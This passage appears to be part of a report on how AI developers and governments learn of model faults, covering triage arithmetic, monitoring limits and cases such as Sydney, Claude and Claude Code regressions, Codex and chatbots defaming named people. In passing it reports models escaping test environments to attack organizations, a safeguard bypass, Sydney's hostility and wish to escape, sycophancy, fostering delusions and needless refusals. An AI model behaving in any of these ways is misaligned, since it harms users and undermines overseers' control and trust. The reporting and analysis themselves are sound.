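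The government can reply that it had to act before it knew how much the bypass unlocked. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. If the bypass had unlocked everything Mythos could do, a weekend's delay might have given criminals time to attack banks or hospitals, whereas a false alarm would have left customers without service for a few days. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause but a weaker one for keeping the controls for 18 days, since officials could have checked Anthropic's comparison with other models early on.

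The false alarm also kept security teams from using Fable or Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, and programmers still have to put up with the extra refusals. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as warning that the directive could discourage developers from being open with the government. That would be a particular problem for voluntary agreements, because a developer that expects a minor flaw to trigger a shutdown has a good reason to share fewer flaws.

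Anthropic responded, at least publicly, by offering the government expanded early access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It also opened its program for cyber jailbreaks and began drafting its severity scale. Amazon's finding would probably get the lowest grade on that scale because other models could do the same things. However, Anthropic wrote the scale after this dispute and was unlikely to propose one that proved the government right.

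### Faults outside national security

Even a government channel that worked perfectly would miss most of what ordinary users complain about. The 2024 agreements covered safety risks in general terms, but NIST described the 2026 agreements as being about national security. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework concerns their ability to hack. More than a month later the White House had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether it covered anything else.

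CAISI's work with the company Scale AI has a similar focus. In October they released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 models on it and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry after the company asked which area of national security to start with.

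There is a good case for this focus. Governments have classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that AI companies lack, but a government chemist has no such advantage in judging whether a chatbot is encouraging a user's delusions. A biological attack could also kill far more people than a misleading answer. Some of the work protects ordinary users directly, since the flaws in ChatGPT Agent could have let an attacker impersonate them.

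The Commerce Department has made CAISI the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. If CAISI tests mostly for weapons and hacking, there may be no comparable government test of whether a chatbot invents a criminal record for a named person, forgets what a user told it or worsens a user's distress. NIST's announcements do not mention any way for the public to suggest such tests.

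Testers would need to change their methods as well as the subjects they cover. Testing a model with its safeguards removed can show whether it could help make a nerve agent, but that model may behave quite differently from the product people use at home. To catch something like Brooks's delusion, testers would have to hold very long conversations with the ordinary version and look for harm that can't be seen in any single answer.

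## How developers sort the reports they receive

Ordinary users already have the very long conversations that government testers would need to imitate, and some of them complain about what happened. Their complaints reach the developer along with billing questions, password problems and requests for new features. OpenAI receives millions of support tickets a year. To find and fix a fault reported in these messages, a company has to combine duplicates, label reports by subject, group related ones, choose some for people to read, reproduce the fault and pass it to someone who can order a repair.

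### Duplicates, labels and groups

Unlike crash reports, complaints about a model's behavior rarely share any wording, so software has to compare their meaning. One common method converts each report into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then treats reports with sufficiently similar numbers as duplicates.

Developers who group similar reports have to decide how similar two reports must be to count as the same problem. If the standard is too loose, one complaint that a chatbot invented a court case gets lost among a hundred that it invented a restaurant. If it is too strict, reports of one widespread fault are separated and look like many trivial faults. No standard would have worked well for the Claude Code bug of spring 2026, because it led some users to complain of forgetfulness and others of vanishing usage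 allowances.

Duplicate reports are also worth counting when a behavior comes and goes, because forty similar reports from strangers are much better evidence than one. A security bounty program, by contrast, can pay the first reporter and close the other reports, because one working demonstration proves the flaw.

Developers can find it hard to tell whether forty reports are similar. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave other details to a free-text box. Reports may therefore leave out the model's version, how the user accessed it, and the user's location, which matters because local laws differ.

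OpenAI (2025) reports that it uses classifiers to sort support tickets into product areas and themes, and charts to show which issues are growing. Employees can ask questions in plain language, and GPT-5 summarizes the relevant tickets and estimates how common a problem is. This analysis used to take a data scientist weeks. When business customers were slow to adopt connectors, a ChatGPT feature, the system traced the problem to a bug in setup, so engineers could prioritize the repair.

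The system is useful for problems that many customers mention or that a manager thinks to ask about. Allan Brooks's complaint about his delusion fitted neither description. Judging by OpenAI's first personal reply, the company had probably labeled his message as a question about settings, so it would have been one ticket among many. A manager asking what was driving tickets that quarter would not have seen it, but one asking whether any users described psychological harm might have.

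OpenAI says the system's results agreed with tickets that its staff had classified by hand, but it gives no error rates. Later, managers compared the findings with what they were already hearing from customers, and "when it matched, they leaned in". This second check is weaker, because managers who trust the system mainly when it agrees with them may dismiss reports that should change their minds.

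### Reproduction and escalation

After someone reads a report and takes it seriously, engineers try to reproduce the fault. If it appears in a fraction *f* of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, an engineer needs 29 attempts when the fault appears 10% of the time, and 299 when it appears 1% of the time.

A program can run 299 attempts quickly, although a person or another model still has to check the answers for the fault. Finding the right conditions is harder. If the fault appears only after three weeks of conversation, no number of attempts in a fresh chat may reproduce it. Engineers who have the transcript can replay the conversation up to the point where it went wrong, so a poorly written report that includes the whole chat may help more than a well-written one without it.

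Staff also have to judge how serious the fault is. Academic researchers told Longpre and colleagues that ratings must separate harm to individuals from harm to society. Otherwise, a severe injury could get a low score because it affects only one person.

Escalation can fail even when the reporter has direct access to top executives. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned top executives by email about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The newspaper also says that OpenAI at first dismissed several security flaws found by independent researchers. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues.

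These employees' warning failed at the last step because the executives had a deadline to meet. It did not have to get past a chatbot or a sorting program, so better triage would not have helped. Other reports do get through, and CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes six that OpenAI made public.

### Why staff read the gated pile first

Most reports never reach an executive, and simple arithmetic explains much of why. Suppose a developer's open channel receives 100,000 reports in a month, of which 100 describe real new flaws. Its gated channel receives 200, of which 40 do. The developer runs both sets through the same filter, which passes 90% of the reports that describe real new flaws and 5% of the rest. A person then spends ten minutes on each remaining report.

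| | Open channel | Gated channel |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reports received | 100,000 | 200 |
| Real new flaws among them | 100 | 40 |
| Real flaws the filter passes | 90 | 36 |
| Other reports the filter passes | 4,995 | 8 |
| Reports left to read | 5,085 | 44 |
| Share of these that are real | 1.8% | 82% |
| Total reading time | 848 hours | 7 hours |
| Reading time per real flaw | 9.4 hours | 12 minutes |

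The filter works equally well on both channels, but the results differ because of the *base rate*, the share of reports that were real before filtering. Passing the filter multiplies the odds that a report is real by 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18. In the gated channel, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 4.5 to 1. In the open channel, they start at 1 to 999 and rise to only about 1 to 56. For the open channel to match the gated one, the filter could wrongly pass only 20 of the 99,900 reports that aren't real, instead of 4,995.

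A reader with one free day should therefore start with the gated pile, and doing so doesn't require any prejudice against ordinary users. Reading the open pile first would be justified only if the flaws reported there were, on average, about 46 times as important as those in the gated pile.

But the open pile still contains two and a half times as many real flaws, and the reader will finish the gated pile within the day. These figures are a reason to read gated reports first, but not to read only those. About five full-time readers could keep up with the open pile. If each cost the company $60 an hour, it would spend about $565 on reading for every real flaw, slightly less than the average reward of $591 from OpenAI's security bounty in spring 2026. Reproduction would cost extra in both cases.

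This conclusion depends heavily on the invented base rate. If only 10 of the 100,000 open reports were real, staff would have to read for about 93 hours to find each one, and the company might do better to spend the money on more testers. If several people reported each flaw, grouping the reports would save staff time, since they could read one or two from each group. OpenAI's account of its ticket system does not give the share of tickets that turn out to describe flaws, which an outsider would need to settle the matter.

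### Faults too rare for testers

The gated channel also depends on testers meeting the fault in the first place. Suppose a fault occurs once in every million conversations, and a developer's testers hold 100,000 conversations before release. Their chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

Before release, a developer would need to test about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million. After release, if the public holds 100 million conversations a day, the fault appears about 100 times a day. That volume is realistic for the largest product. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week, that would be about 129 million a day.

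If one sighting in 1,000 leads to a report, the developer receives one report every ten days on average. But there is a 37% chance that no report arrives in the first ten days, and a 5% chance that none arrives in the first thirty. By the time the first report arrives, about 1,000 people will typically have encountered the fault.

If staff read one open report in 20, they will first see a report of the fault after about 200 days on average, when the fault has appeared some 20,000 times. If they read every open report, they would see one 190 days sooner, which would spare about 19,000 people the fault.

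Good testers can do better than these figures suggest because they look for particular faults. An expert looking for jailbreaks may encounter them thousands of times more often than the public does. Testers lose this advantage when nobody thought to look for a fault, or when it depends on circumstances they rarely reproduce, such as a minority language or a month of lonely late-night conversation. The public's 100 million conversations a day are probably a better test for those faults.

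### How an unread channel stays unread

A company could easily fail to learn any of this about its own open channel. Suppose a manager assigns each month's reading time according to how many flaws each channel produced the month before. In the first month, staff read the 44 gated reports, find 36 flaws and never get to the open pile. The manager therefore records no flaws from the open channel, whether it contained 90 or none, and gives it no reading time in the second month either.

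The manager's low opinion of the channel can also become accurate over time. Users who never hear back have little reason to write another careful report, so the remaining reports may well become vaguer and angrier. A filter trained on reports of confirmed flaws makes this worse, because nearly all of those reports would come from experts, and the filter would learn to select reports that sound like theirs.

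Reading a random sample breaks this loop. If staff read 300 of the 5,085 open reports that passed the filter, they will need about 50 hours and should find about five real flaws. The chance that they find none is about 0.5%. Five flaws in 300 reports would suggest that the whole pile contains about 85, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 200. This estimate is imprecise, but even its low end is close to the 36 flaws in the gated pile, so the manager could no longer dismiss the open channel as worthless.

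The sample has to be random. If staff pick the reports that look most promising, they will tend to choose ones with clear English and exact steps, and will mostly learn how many flaws good writers find. Staff also need to investigate the sampled reports more thoroughly than usual. Otherwise they will count a vague report of a real flaw as noise, which is the mistake they are trying to measure.

Sampling rejected reports is a poor way to find the filter's mistakes. In the example, the filter rejects 94,915 open reports, only 10 of them real, so a sample of 300 would contain no real ones about 97% of the time. An easier test, which a developer could run in a few days, is to take flaws that experts have already confirmed, rewrite the reports as an ordinary user might word them, and count how many the filter passes. If it passes 90% of the experts' versions but only 40% of the rewritten ones,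 the filter is rejecting more than half of ordinary users' valid reports before anybody reads them.

### Whether monitoring can replace reports

Software that can examine every conversation has large advantages over user reports. It can detect a fault without anyone having to notice it, find a form or explain the problem well, and the user's job title or contacts need not affect the result. OpenAI says its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. To find child sexual abuse material, it also uses a classifier from the child-safety organization Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

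Monitoring may also catch problems that the user is unable to recognize. According to Fortune, Brooks believed ChatGPT for about three weeks and stopped with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Until then he had no reason to report ChatGPT for deluding him, but software that looks for signs of delusion could have flagged the conversation much earlier.

In spring 2025, though, OpenAI was not yet looking for such signs, Khaleej Times reported. Users' reports are one of the main ways the company learns about new kinds of problems, because a classifier finds only the kinds it was built to find.

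Rare problems are hard to monitor even after a company knows about them. OpenAI says that conversations involving psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change its figures. If 0.07% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI once estimated, that would be 630,000 people. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 9.6 million people, only 6% of them correctly. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1.1%, the classifier would wrongly flag another 900,000 people, more than the total number of real cases.

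The base-rate problem therefore affects monitoring as much as open channels. Monitoring produces many alerts in place of many reports, and someone still has to decide which alerts to read.

### What monitoring looks for

Much of the monitoring OpenAI describes is designed to catch users who misbehave. When its systems detect someone planning to harm others, a small team trained on its usage policies reviews the conversation. The team can ban the account, and OpenAI may refer an imminent threat to the police. When OpenAI published this description in August 2025, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In a later description of how it enforces its rules, OpenAI also says it revokes access for people who try to use its products to plan violence.

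These precautions are sensible, but banning a user does not fix a flaw in the model. Brooks had not broken any rule that would justify a ban. A reviewer trained to look for dangerous users could read his transcript, correctly decide that he was not a threat, and close the case.

OpenAI has also worked on recognizing danger that builds up over time. ChatGPT can now use *safety summaries*, which give it relevant context when it answers. In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in those involving suicide or self-harm. These results suggest that ChatGPT can identify what matters in a sensitive conversation fairly well. But the summaries are used to help ChatGPT answer the user, and engineers would learn about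 a flaw from them only if OpenAI also collected and studied them for that purpose.

Privacy-preserving analysis is better suited to finding new problems. Typically, a model summarizes many conversations and removes personal details. Software then groups similar summaries and shows staff only the groups with enough people to protect each person's identity. Staff do not have to decide in advance what to look for, so they might notice that many users have begun discussing secret discoveries with a chatbot.

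The minimum group size that protects privacy also hides rare faults. Suppose a company analyzes 100,000 of its 100 million daily conversations and shows staff only groups of at least 50 conversations. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations would enter the sample about once every ten days, so staff would first see it after about 500 days. A user's report of the same fault would arrive after ten days on average.

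### OpenAI's chat reviewers

Alerts help only if the people who receive them can keep up. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

OpenAI presents a small review team as a way to protect privacy. It says its long-term plan is to build fully automated systems to detect safety problems, and that only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, may ever reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". Many users would surely prefer that to having a stranger read their private conversations. But a small team can review only a few alerts, and at ChatGPT's scale, false alarms from even a good classifier make it difficult to keep the number low.

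Leaked documents described in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) show that OpenAI does have people read users' prompts, some of which contain sensitive personal information, but to improve its models. There are hundreds of these contractors, according to *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026). They may not be trained to deal with someone in crisis, and OpenAI could not simply move them to the other team. Still, if OpenAI can pay hundreds of people to read chats, it could probably afford a few more to read complaints, especially since those users have asked for someone to read what they sent.

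The title of the Pulitzer Center's story concerns help that comes too late, which is a disaster for a person in danger. Late review can still help find flaws in the model. A reviewer who reads a conversation three weeks later cannot help that user but can recognize a pattern and protect the next user, provided that the reviewer's job includes reporting on the model as well as on the user.

### What only the user knows

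Even a perfect reading of a conversation cannot show what happened outside it. If a chatbot tells an employer that a job applicant has a criminal record, the text may look normal, and only the applicant knows that the claim is false. A nurse knows that a patient takes a medicine at night, even if the AI scribe wrote otherwise. When a model recommends too high a dose, monitoring software may detect the mistake, but it cannot detect whether the user swallowed the tablets. The recommendation is a flaw, and it becomes an incident if the user acts on it, so a developer that relies on monitoring alone will usually have to guess whether that happened.

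The user also knows what they wanted. Someone who stops replying may have got a good answer or given up in disgust. The transcript may be the same in both cases, but a short complaint would show that the user was dissatisfied.

Users may also fail to notice an invented source or a check that an agent never ran, but software can catch both by comparing the answer with the source or the log. Monitoring and reports find partly different faults, so a developer can use each to check the other. If many users complain about something the classifiers never flag, the classifiers need improvement. Users may be unable to recognize a problem that the classifiers flag but nobody reports.

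User reports may become more important as privacy improves. OpenAI plans to offer client-side encryption, which would prevent anyone but the user, including OpenAI, from reading messages. Automated detection would still escalate the most serious cases, but engineers investigating a lesser fault would need the user to send them the conversation.

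## Faults that ordinary users reported first

Ordinary users noticed several faults before the developers did, and the developers later confirmed them. Most of these cases have fairly clear dates, which show how long the developer took to act on a correct report and what else was happening when it did.

### Microsoft's Sydney

In late 2020, Microsoft began testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India. On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user posting as Deepa Gupta complained about it on Microsoft's support forum. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Sydney became rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report its behavior, it answered, "No one will listen to you or believe you."

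When a user reported problems with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney on a company forum, the support agent who first replied did not understand the post and asked whether it was about Bing, according to Matsakis (2023) in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*. Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. Sydney was the code name of an experiment that Microsoft had apparently not told its forum staff about, so the agent was probably not being careless.

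Microsoft released a preview of its new Bing chatbot in February 2023. In the middle of that month, the *New York Times* put technology columnist Kevin Roose's conversation with it on the front page. The chatbot had told Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape and that it loved him.

On February 19, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He added that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day Ben Schmidt, an executive at the mapping company Nomic, drew attention to Gupta's post. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

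Gupta had already discovered such behavior outside the lab and told Microsoft about it when the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that it would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Scott may have been right that lab testing could not have found it.

Microsoft may not have ignored the early complaints. A spokesperson said that lessons from the early tests had informed the company's work on the new Bing. *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose*, a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports that Microsoft had spent months trying to fix aggressive answers like those users posted in November. If so, somebody at Microsoft took the complaints seriously, but Parakhin did not know about them and the repairs fell short. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that work was a response to users.

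By February 21, 90 days after Gupta's post but only days after Roose's article, Microsoft had limited the length of conversations. It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model and produce a tone Microsoft had not intended. Roose's position surely helped, but Microsoft was also hearing from far more people by then because it had opened the preview to testers in more than 169 countries. Other users were also posting similar conversations.

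Matsakis thinks executives can be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but not for being surprised. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn another chatbot, Tay, within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages, so the company had good reason to search for complaints like Gupta's before the launch. Such a search would be difficult now because the forum is offline. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) reports that the thread survives in an archived copy.

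### The three bugs in Claude in 2025

Three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that users began complaining in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic started investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent.

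The largest bug affected few requests at first, which helps to explain the delay. According to Anthropic's postmortem, it sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers when it began on August 5, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

Suppose users dislike 5% of Claude's normal answers and 50% of those from the wrong servers. If a bug sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, the share of disliked answers rises from 5% to about 5.4%, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. Only about 1 in 13 of the disliked answers would be due to the bug. If it sends 16% of requests there, users would dislike about 12% of answers, and the bug would account for two-thirds of those. The early complaints about the bug would have been just as accurate as the later ones, but far outnumbered by complaints about other things.

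Anthropic's tests failed to capture the problems users were describing. Willison quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a faulty model could still reach the right answer in a test. Privacy controls also limited what engineers could check themselves.

Some of Anthropic's most valuable customers would have been little help in finding this bug. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which companies can buy Claude, the bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's equivalent, Vertex AI, it affected fewer than 0.0004%. If Anthropic had asked a large company on Vertex AI whether Claude was getting worse, the company would probably have said no, which would have been true of its own experience. Many large customers buy directly from Anthropic,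 so the bug did not cleanly separate powerful users from ordinary ones. But a developer that trusted only a few important customers could miss a fault like this.

The other two bugs appeared in the last week of August, while the first was getting worse. An unrelated problem had also affected Claude's Opus models for 56.5 hours, according to *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025). Users who reported different symptoms were therefore often describing different faults.

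Anthropic stopped one of the later bugs on September 2 and fixed the first on September 4, about a month after the first complaints. On September 9 it announced that it had resolved two problems and thanked users for the "detailed community reports" that had helped to isolate them. Its account does not credit the fixes to any prominent person's complaint. Ordinary users got a fix here because so many of them complained, an advantage that people with a rarer fault would not have had.

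### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code's users had to wait longer the following spring, and this time they included an executive at a well-known company. Anthropic had reduced the tool's default reasoning effort on March 4 and accidentally made it forgetful on March 26. On April 16, while still dealing with complaints about those faults, it introduced a third by telling the new Opus 4.7 model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. This was meant to make the model less wordy, but one of Anthropic's broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

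The most detailed complaint appeared on April 2 on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. According to VentureBeat (2026), it drew on 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening or editing a file. The analysis found that Claude had begun reading less code before editing it and stopping too early more often.

The complaint came from an account called StellarAccident, which people soon connected to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. PC Gamer put her job title in its headline, *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. Ordinary users on Reddit had already been making similar complaints.

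Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on April 6, thanking Laurenzo for the careful analysis but disputing its main conclusion. Cherny argued that the logs seemed to contain less reasoning partly because Anthropic had stopped displaying it. Two other changes had affected how long Claude actually reasoned. The model had set the length itself since February 9, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort, a change it announced in a dialog box and users could reverse.

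Cherny's point about hidden reasoning was a fair answer to part of the analysis, because reasoning left out of a log cannot be measured from it. But it does not explain why Claude opened fewer files before making a change, which the log does record. A Hacker News user who claimed to have written the report added, in *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, that the decline had continued even with effort set to its maximum. If so, the lower default effort could not fully explain it.

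The forgetfulness bug, which Cherny's reply did not mention, could explain some of what remained, but it began in late March, whereas Laurenzo's analysis dated the decline from February. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that the reported symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic confirmed, although the company has not verified every claim. Laurenzo was right that Claude Code had got worse, but it is less clear whether she was right about when the decline started or how much reasoning Claude had lost.

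Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7, the day after Cherny's reply. The public changelog, as VentureBeat describes it, lists Team and Enterprise customers, programmers who pay by usage and customers of three cloud platforms, but not individual subscribers. Anthropic's postmortem also dates the reversal to April 7 and says that all users now get the higher setting, but it gives no separate date for individuals. If the changelog is complete, businesses got the fix first. Individuals could raise the setting in Claude Code, but *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Pro subscribers could not do so in the desktop app or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks.

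Anthropic's public statements lagged behind its repairs. It fixed the forgetfulness bug on April 10. On April 11, Thariq Shihipar, an employee, denied that the company degraded its models to cope with demand and said it had found no evidence for the strongest claims. His denial was consistent with Anthropic's later account, because the bug was an accident. But users who had just spent two weeks with a forgetful assistant could easily have taken it as a denial that anything was wrong. When journalists asked about the complaints later that week, Anthropic referred them to a post that Cherny had written on March 6, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

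Anthropic published its full explanation on April 23, 50 days after the first change. Some users said they felt "gaslit", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, welcomed the explanation but called a month's wait "crummy". A company cannot explain a bug before finding it, but Anthropic could have said publicly in March that it was investigating.

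It is hard to say how much Laurenzo's position mattered. Anthropic had begun investigating a month before her post, and it did not name her when it thanked users for their reports. Her title probably affected the publicity more than the engineering. Her work also gave her older session logs to analyze, which most users lacked. The Hacker News user pointed out that Claude Code keeps its logs for only 20 days by default, so by April most people could no longer compare their sessions with those from January.

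### False statements about named people

Developers have responded in very different ways to people who complained that a chatbot had made something up about them.

In 2023, ChatGPT generated false statements that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood had been the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue for defamation and gave OpenAI 28 days to act, and in April the company agreed to filter out the false statements, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024).

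The filter made ChatGPT end any conversation that included Hood's name. In late 2024, users found that it did the same for several other names, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain and the CNBC news anchor David Faber. Turley had written in 2023 about a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT had invented. The filter on his name seems to have been OpenAI's response, but he said that he had not sued and that the company had never contacted him about the scandal.

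OpenAI did not explain its list, so the reason for each block is partly guesswork. A writer at Techdirt accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation as fact. Ars Technica's reporter, Benj Edwards, replied in the comments on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* that the filter dated from the agreement with Hood. The timing supports his explanation for Hood's name, but the evidence for the other names is weaker. OpenAI said it had blocked one name, David Mayer, by mistake. Ars Technica found no block on the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, so even a lawsuit did not always lead to a block.

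Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it and anyone who needs to use it, such as a teacher who wants help with a class list that includes a pupil called David Faber. The block also did not apply to the version of OpenAI's models that programmers use, so it hid the false statement from only some people.

Google acted much faster for Marsha Blackburn, a US senator. On October 31, 2025, Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive saying that Google's Gemma model had invented allegations of sexual misconduct against her. A few hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, according to Whitwam (2025) in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*.

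Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that Google kept Gemma available to developers but said it was not meant to answer consumers' factual questions. Google had removed the model from a website within hours of Senator Marsha Blackburn's complaint, but this did not correct its statements about her. Three weeks later, on November 21, she wrote again to complain that Google had not responded meaningfully, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025).

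Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was and read that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

The European privacy group noyb filed a complaint about Holmen's case with Norway's data protection authority. The complaint, described in noyb's *AI hallucinations* (March 20, 2025), asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output, adjust the model and pay a fine. In an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI had told noyb that it could block false information in some answers but could not correct it.

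By the time noyb announced the complaint, ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, because OpenAI had made it search the web when someone asked about a person. OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version. noyb replied that the false story may still be in the model, and that Holmen has no way to check.

Holmen arguably got a better remedy than Hood or Turley, because ChatGPT could look up his name instead of refusing to discuss it, and other people got the same improvement. But OpenAI did not make the change for him, whereas it acted specifically on the cases of Hood and Turley, who were prominent. If web searches had failed to help, Holmen would have had to rely on a privacy group and a regulator. These few examples are consistent with status affecting how OpenAI responds, but they cannot establish it, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many ordinary people have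 asked it to block a false statement or how often it agreed.

### The dates compared

The table gives the dates for the main cases. A prominent report means one from somebody with an important position or a large audience.

| Fault | First known user report | First prominent report | Developer's response | Fix or other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney's hostile answers | November 23, 2022 | Mid-February 2023 | Acknowledged by February 21, 2023 | Shorter conversations by February 21, 2023 |
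| Three bugs in Claude | Early August 2025 | None known | Acknowledged in early September 2025 | September 2–12, 2025 |
| Claude Code's decline | Early March 2026 | April 2, 2026 | Partial reply April 6, full account April 23, 2026 | April 7, 10 and 20, 2026 |
| False claim about Hood | By April 2023, from Hood | Same report | Agreed to a filter in April 2023 | Filter, possibly from April 2023 |
| False claim about Turley | April 2023, from Turley | Same report | No contact with Turley | Name block, found in late 2024 |
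| False claim about Blackburn | October 2025, from Blackburn | Same report | October 31, 2025 | Gemma removed from AI Studio, October 31, 2025 |
| False claim about Holmen | Not public | March 20, 2025, through noyb | Said it had updated its models | Web search, before March 20, 2025 |

In the cases of Sydney, Claude Code and Blackburn, the developers acted within about a week of the prominent report. This is weaker evidence that status matters than it looks, because prominent people often speak up when a problem has become hard to miss. Laurenzo's post followed a month of complaints, and Roose's article came out while Microsoft was running a much larger test. Response time also depends on the kind of remedy. Google could remove a model from a website in an afternoon, while Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause of the forgetfulness bug.

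The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 is a partial exception to the pattern. OpenAI released it despite its own experts' doubts, then withdrew it within days because of ordinary users' public complaints.

### Complaints that developers did not confirm

Many users can sincerely report the same fault and still be wrong. After OpenAI released a new version of its Codex coding model on September 15, 2025, a growing number of people said that Codex was getting worse. OpenAI assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time for a week. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* on October 31 that the engineers had found no large fault that could explain a steady decline.

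OpenAI did find several small faults in Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. Codex also lost accuracy in long sessions because it repeatedly replaced the conversation with a summary to save space. A separate bug occasionally made it switch languages mid-sentence, so anyone who had reported an English answer that turned into Korean was describing a real fault. That bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

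Other users described their experience correctly but were wrong about the cause. They said Codex had become slow. The servers' response times had improved, but in a few sessions engineers saw Codex retrying tasks and waiting longer each time, so those users' work could well have taken longer.

During the investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as the public and improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the hardware that produced it. With better tools and more reports, they were soon triaging more than 100 issues a day.

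Even this investigation apparently missed a fault that johnzfitch describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. The fault entered Codex on October 1, in a change meant to make the program more secure. johnzfitch reported it on January 8, 2026, with the cause, steps to reproduce it and measurements of its effect, and a fix was ready the next day. This is the reporter's own account, but it links to the public report and the repair. A user who had complained about the fault in October might have concluded from OpenAI's findings that they had imagined it.

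Some claims that Claude had got worse rested on weak evidence. On April 12, 2026, the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its test for made-up answers, and presented this as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. VentureBeat reports that Paul Calcraft, an independent researcher, then noticed that the earlier run had 6 tasks and the later one 30. On the 6 tasks they shared, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. BridgeMind's conclusion was still partly true, because Claude Code had two faults around that time.

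People may also get used to a model. Axios mentions the theory that a tool seems magical at first, then users notice more of its mistakes as their expectations rise. A developer who has seen many such complaints could reasonably become skeptical of the next one.

Users' failure to notice a fault is poor evidence that none exists. When Laurenzo's analysis reached Hacker News, several heavy users of Claude Code replied that they had noticed nothing, and one cited an independent tracker that showed no issue. Anthropic has since confirmed that two faults were active that day. Some of these users explained that they broke work into small steps and checked each one, which would have hidden a fault that mostly harmed long, loosely supervised tasks.

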